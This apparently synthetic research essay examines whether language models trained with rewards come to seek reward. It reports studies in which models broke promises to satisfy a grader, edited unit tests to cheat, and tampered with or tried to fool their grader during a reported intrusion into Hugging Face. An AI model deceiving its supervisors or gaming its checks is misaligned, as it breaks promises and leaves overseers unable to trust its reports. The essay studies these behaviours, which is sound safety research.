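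Schulz predicts that a noisy checker slows a model's later learning in proportion to the noise, and proposes testing this by randomly reassigning the rewards for a growing share of the problems in a real training run. The slowdown should depend on how closely the reward follows the model's output, not on whether the reward is right. Later learning should therefore be as fast with a checker that always passes the same wrong answer as with a perfect checker, but slower with one that makes mistakes at random.

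## Do trained models act on what they believe will be rewarded?

Schulz's copies learned a new task faster if their earlier rewards had depended on their answers, but a model that acts purely out of habit can also learn fast. There are reasonable arguments that verified rewards would produce habits, and also that they would produce models that act for the sake of reward.

The policy-gradient rule makes whatever preceded a reward more likely and keeps no record of what the reward was. In *Habits Without Values* (2019), Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig describe animal habits in a similar way. Whenever an animal acts in a given situation, the strength H of each habit changes as follows:

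action taken: H increases by α · (1 − H)

every other action: H decreases by α · H

Neither line includes reward. Reward matters only indirectly, because a separate goal-directed system learns which actions are rewarded and repeats them until they become habits. The policy-gradient rule does use reward, so it also makes failed attempts less likely. Training a model to imitate written answers is closer to the two lines, because it strengthens every answer in the text. But none of these rules stores an outcome that could later lose its value to the learner.

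In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that reward adjusts a model's weights and need not be something the model pursues. In Turner's view, training strengthens the computations that led to success. If those were about finding a coin, the trained agent will tend to look for coins, and it will pursue reward itself only if thoughts about reward helped produce the successful actions. An agent may even learn something simpler than looking for coins. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of a level and learned only to run to the right.

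However, running to the right stops working when the coin moves, and a reasoning model in training meets many kinds of problem with different checkers. A model that works out what a checker will accept can earn rewards on a kind of problem it has never seen. Some models do reason like this. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, gives an example in which a model answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number, because a stray block of text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones.

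Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) describe a larger case in *Alignment by Socialization*. During a test in the summer of 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were working on cybersecurity tasks, and about 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Independent investigators found that much of the agents' activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Brennan and colleagues point out that this finding does not establish how the agents came to behave that way.

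### Belief and desire

Dickinson's two criteria for goal-directed action, belief that it causes an outcome and desire for that outcome, need different tests.

To test for the belief, an experimenter changes how the outcome depends on the action but leaves the value of the outcome alone, as Hammond did by giving rats free water. With a language model, the experimenter has to change the model's beliefs without giving it new rewards, because enough new rewards would change even a pure habit. Brennan and colleagues model a habitual learner, which counts how often each of two actions has earned a reward and chooses between them in those proportions. If the rule for rewards changes, this learner adjusts only as new rewards arrive, so reading about the change would not affect it.

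To test for the desire, the experimenter makes the outcome less attractive without changing the belief, as in the devaluation experiments with rats. With a language model, the experimenter must first decide what the outcome is. The model never receives the number that scales the update, so the outcome has to be something the model can represent, such as a grader's approval.

Some evidence suggests that models represent graders and that this affects what they do. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on its model Claude Fable 5, which found that the model's internal activations differed between environments that were easier and harder to exploit for reward. When Anthropic's researchers pushed the activations away from the model's representation of a grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training.

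### Teaching o3 what its grader wants

Højmark and colleagues call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as a model that does what its developers intend. To tell the two apart, the researchers, from OpenAI and the AI-safety organisation Apollo Research, gave models false beliefs in which what the grader rewards conflicts with what someone else wants.

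They studied four checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint, the procedure was:

1. The researchers described a fictional world in which the grader prefers one coding style and another authority prefers the opposite. For example, the grader gives higher scores to list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while OpenAI's leadership wants for-loops, which do the same job in more lines.
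2. A language model turned each authority's preference into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers.
3. They trained a copy of the checkpoint to predict the text of both sets of documents, about 20 million tokens in total.
4. They trained a second copy on documents in which the two authorities had swapped preferences.
5. Both copies wrote code, and a program measured how often each used comprehensions.

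If R is the share of attempts that use comprehensions, the gap between the copies is

Δ = logit R(grader wants comprehensions) − logit R(grader wants loops)

where logit R = log(R/(1 − R)), and the other authority wants the opposite in each case. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The logit scale prevents the gap from shrinking merely because a model already uses one style nearly all the time.

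The researchers put the beliefs into the weights because a model would probably doubt such odd claims in a prompt, or recognise them as a test. The documents describe only what the authorities prefer and never show an AI model following a preference, so the model can't simply copy that behaviour from them.

The experiment covered three pairs of coding styles and four authorities: the grader, users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Combining the three style pairs with the six possible pairs of authorities, in two directions each, took 36 trained copies per checkpoint, or 144 in all. The copies then wrote code in 14 tests.

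Averaged over these tests, the gap in favour of the grader rose from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever authority the grader was compared with. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The rise was clearest on short Python tasks and on a test in which the model has to make a promise. It was smaller, and the evidence for it was mixed, on a test involving ethical dilemmas and on one using longer programming exercises.

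Højmark and colleagues then used the same method on honesty. In the promise test, the model needs administrator rights to use a file-editing tool, and to get them, it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. It can finish the task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a leadership that demands honesty, and the other set reversed this. The models broke the promise this often:

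| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in percentage points | Gap on the logit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

In one attempt, the late checkpoint noted that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, which would fail if the model gave up, and decided to make the promise and break it. Højmark and colleagues chose this example because it is striking, but a second test, which pressures the model to falsify a regulatory report, also showed a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

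The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it had seen any documents as when it believed that the grader rewards finishing the task, so the documents did not make it less honest. The opposite belief had a large effect, making the checkpoint keep its promise 91% of the time, even though its leadership supposedly wanted the task finished.

### How far the controls go

The models had to learn about two authorities with opposed preferences because teaching them about one authority at a time had failed. Højmark and colleagues had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please OpenAI's leadership. After learning that EU law favours comprehensions, it concluded that the leadership must support EU law and wrote comprehensions. So its style shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. When the preferences are opposed, a model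 can't follow the grader by assuming that everyone else agrees with it.

Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on versions of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, users or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps always favoured the authority that the model had been trained to please. For the version trained to please the grader, the gap between the grader and users in the use of comprehensions was 81 percentage points. But on the other three tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to weak training and to the original model's leaning towards the grader. How a gap changes during training is therefore more informative than the size of a single gap.

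Redwood Research, another AI-safety organisation, had trained two further models on programming problems with unit tests until they learned to cheat by editing the test files. On comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. Redwood had already judged that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more strongly. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so both models had learned something broader than how to edit them.

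The contrast does have a cost, which is that it measures only relative influence. Suppose the grader's preference shifts the logit by g in its favoured direction and the other authority's preference shifts it by d. The two copies then have logits of c + g − d and c − g + d, where c is the model's usual tendency, and the gap is

Δ = 2(g − d)

The gap can therefore grow because the grader gains influence or because the other authority loses it. If users, the leadership and EU law all lost influence equally, the gaps among them would stay flat and every gap with the grader would rise, as observed. That explanation is less likely because Højmark and colleagues expected the invented EU law to have the least influence to lose. In either case, the later checkpoints give the grader's wishes more weight relative to those of the other authorities.

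Højmark and colleagues put the probability that the average gap rose at 1.000 for each of the grader's opponents. This figure seems to account only for chance in sampling attempts, since each setting used a single trained copy. When they repeated one setting five times with a smaller model, the final rates stayed within 4 points of each other, but any two runs shared more than 80% of their documents. They also considered whether the gap rose because later checkpoints absorb the documents better, or recall them more often by reasoning for longer, and rejected both explanations. The trend does not appear in every measure. On a separate set of tests for reward-seeking, two checkpoints from the run served the grader in 39% to 42% of attempts.

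All the evidence that reward-seeking rises during normal training comes from one run of one model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the rise with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after training on verified rewards, and found no such effect. Reward-seeking may need more reinforcement learning than Olmo 3 received, or the model may not have absorbed the documents. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training settings many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

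### Why this is not a devaluation test

These experiments address the belief criterion by changing which action the model expects the grader to approve. The late checkpoint changes its behaviour without receiving any new reward, which a learner that only counted past rewards could not do.

They do not lower the value of the approval, so they cannot show whether the late checkpoint wants it. The checkpoint may change its coding style because it wants approval, but doing what the grader prefers could also be a habit, triggered by any thought of the grader's preference. A model with this habit would follow each new belief about the preference, even after the approval had lost all its value.

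According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Anthropic's Claude on the most flawed training environments they could find. The model learned to cheat on graded tasks but behaved no worse than the ordinary model elsewhere, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. It would help, however, if the prompt said its work would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. It is hard to tell whether the model was pursuing a good grade or whether signs of grading triggered its cheating, as inserting a lever can trigger a rat to press it.

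A devaluation test could follow the design that Adams and Dickinson used with two foods. Researchers would teach a model about two graders, one that prefers comprehensions and one that prefers double quotation marks. Further documents would then make the first grader's approval worthless, for instance by reporting that the developers now discard its scores. If the model then wrote fewer comprehensions but kept using double quotation marks, it must have been writing comprehensions to get the first grader's approval. Researchers could check that the devaluation had worked by letting the model choose which grader scores its work, just as experimenters check that a rat refuses the devalued food.

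Telling a model that its scores will be discarded would make approval less valuable to it only if it wants approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights. Højmark and colleagues distinguish this motive from valuing approval for itself, although their measure counts both as reward-seeking. A model that valued approval for itself might behave the same after learning that the scores will be discarded, which would make it look like a model acting out of habit.

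### How a trait spreads during training

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that aims to measure the pressures in reinforcement learning that make a trait, such as sensitivity to the grader, more or less common. Until now, researchers have mostly relied on verbal arguments about these pressures.

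The basic idea of selection is easiest to see in the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies to GRPO. Let T be the share of attempts with some trait, such as reasoning about the grader. Suppose each update changes the probability of an attempt by η · π(y) · (r − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward and η sets the size of the step. Adding this up over all attempts with the trait gives

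change in T = η · Cov(trait, reward) = η · T(1 − T) · ΔP

where ΔP is the trait's contingency with reward. This has the same form as the earlier formula for testing solutions for spurious roots. If 5% of attempts reason about the grader, and these pass 60% of the time while the others pass 50% of the time, the change is 0.0048η. If no attempt ever reasons about the grader, the change is zero however useful such reasoning would be, which agrees with Turner's argument.

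*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tested the equation on a small policy with a finite set of actions. Reward depended on a hidden quality of each action, and the trait was only correlated with that quality. Under GRPO, traits with a positive correlation became more common and traits with a negative correlation became rarer, closely following the equation. A trait can therefore spread without causing success, just as restating the question can become more common because it tends to follow a good beginning. Reasoning about graders might spread the same way if the more capable attempts happen to include it.

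The variety of tasks in training could also matter, because tasks share some strategies and not others. Suppose a model makes 100,000 attempts, divided equally among N kinds of task. A trick that works on one kind gets 100,000/N attempts' worth of practice. If a fraction τ of what the model learns on one kind carries over to each of the others, a strategy that works on all of them gets

(100,000/N) · [1 + (N − 1) · τ]

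With one kind of task, the trick and the general strategy get equal practice. With 100 kinds and τ = 0.1, the trick gets 1,000 attempts' worth of practice and the general strategy gets 10,900.

*Physics of RL* builds this idea into a simulation and proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Each attempt either reasons about reward or uses a skill specific to its environment, and both approaches improve with use. In a single environment, reward-seeking wins if it passes more often than the specific skill at the start or improves fast enough to catch up. With more environments, it can start out rarer and still win, but only if reasoning about reward brings an advantage on average and carries over between environments at least as well as the specific skills do. The simulation trains on every environment until learning stops, so adding environments adds training, whereas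 the example above keeps the total at 100,000 attempts.

### Variety of tasks or form of the reward

Training on varied tasks favours general strategies, but reward-seeking is only one of them. A reader of *Physics of RL* objected that arithmetic and careful reading of the question also carry over from task to task. Reward-seeking can spread faster than honest problem-solving only if thinking about the grader helps the model pass when thinking about the task would not.

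Imperfect checkers allow such passes. Suppose a model can solve 30% of its programming problems and, because the tests are weak, could pass 40% of the rest by cheating. When it looks for what the tests will accept, it passes 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 58% of the time, so ΔP for this trait is 0.28. With a clearly stated task and a checker that makes no mistakes, ΔP is close to zero, because the only way to pass is to solve the problem.

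Redwood's models fit this explanation better than one based on variety. Their training covered only programming problems with unit tests, yet the grader's advantage grew by 53 points in gpt-oss-120b, presumably because editing the tests earned so much reward. Varied training is therefore unnecessary for reward-seeking, although it may matter more when cheating is harder. The o3 results can't settle the question, because Højmark and colleagues compared stages of a single run and did not deliberately vary the mixture of tasks or the reward rule.

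The form of the reward seems a weaker explanation than either. Olmo 3 was also trained on verified rewards and showed no effect, so rewarding every correct answer is probably not enough to produce the effect. Under the Price equation, the schedule might matter less than the tasks. If each group gets only one reward, an interval-like rule, a correct attempt earns it with some probability c. On any one problem, this shrinks every trait's contingency by about the same factor, so all traits would spread more slowly but in the same order. The order could change across problems, because c is larger when few attempts are correct, so the rule would favour traits that help on hard problems.

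Researchers could separate the explanations by training copies of one model on 1, 10 or 100 kinds of task and measuring each copy's gap in favour of the grader. Each copy would get the same number of attempts and be trained with either the usual or the interval-like rule. Researchers would also need to vary how easily a model can cheat the checkers, since new kinds of task are likely to add new weaknesses in the checking.
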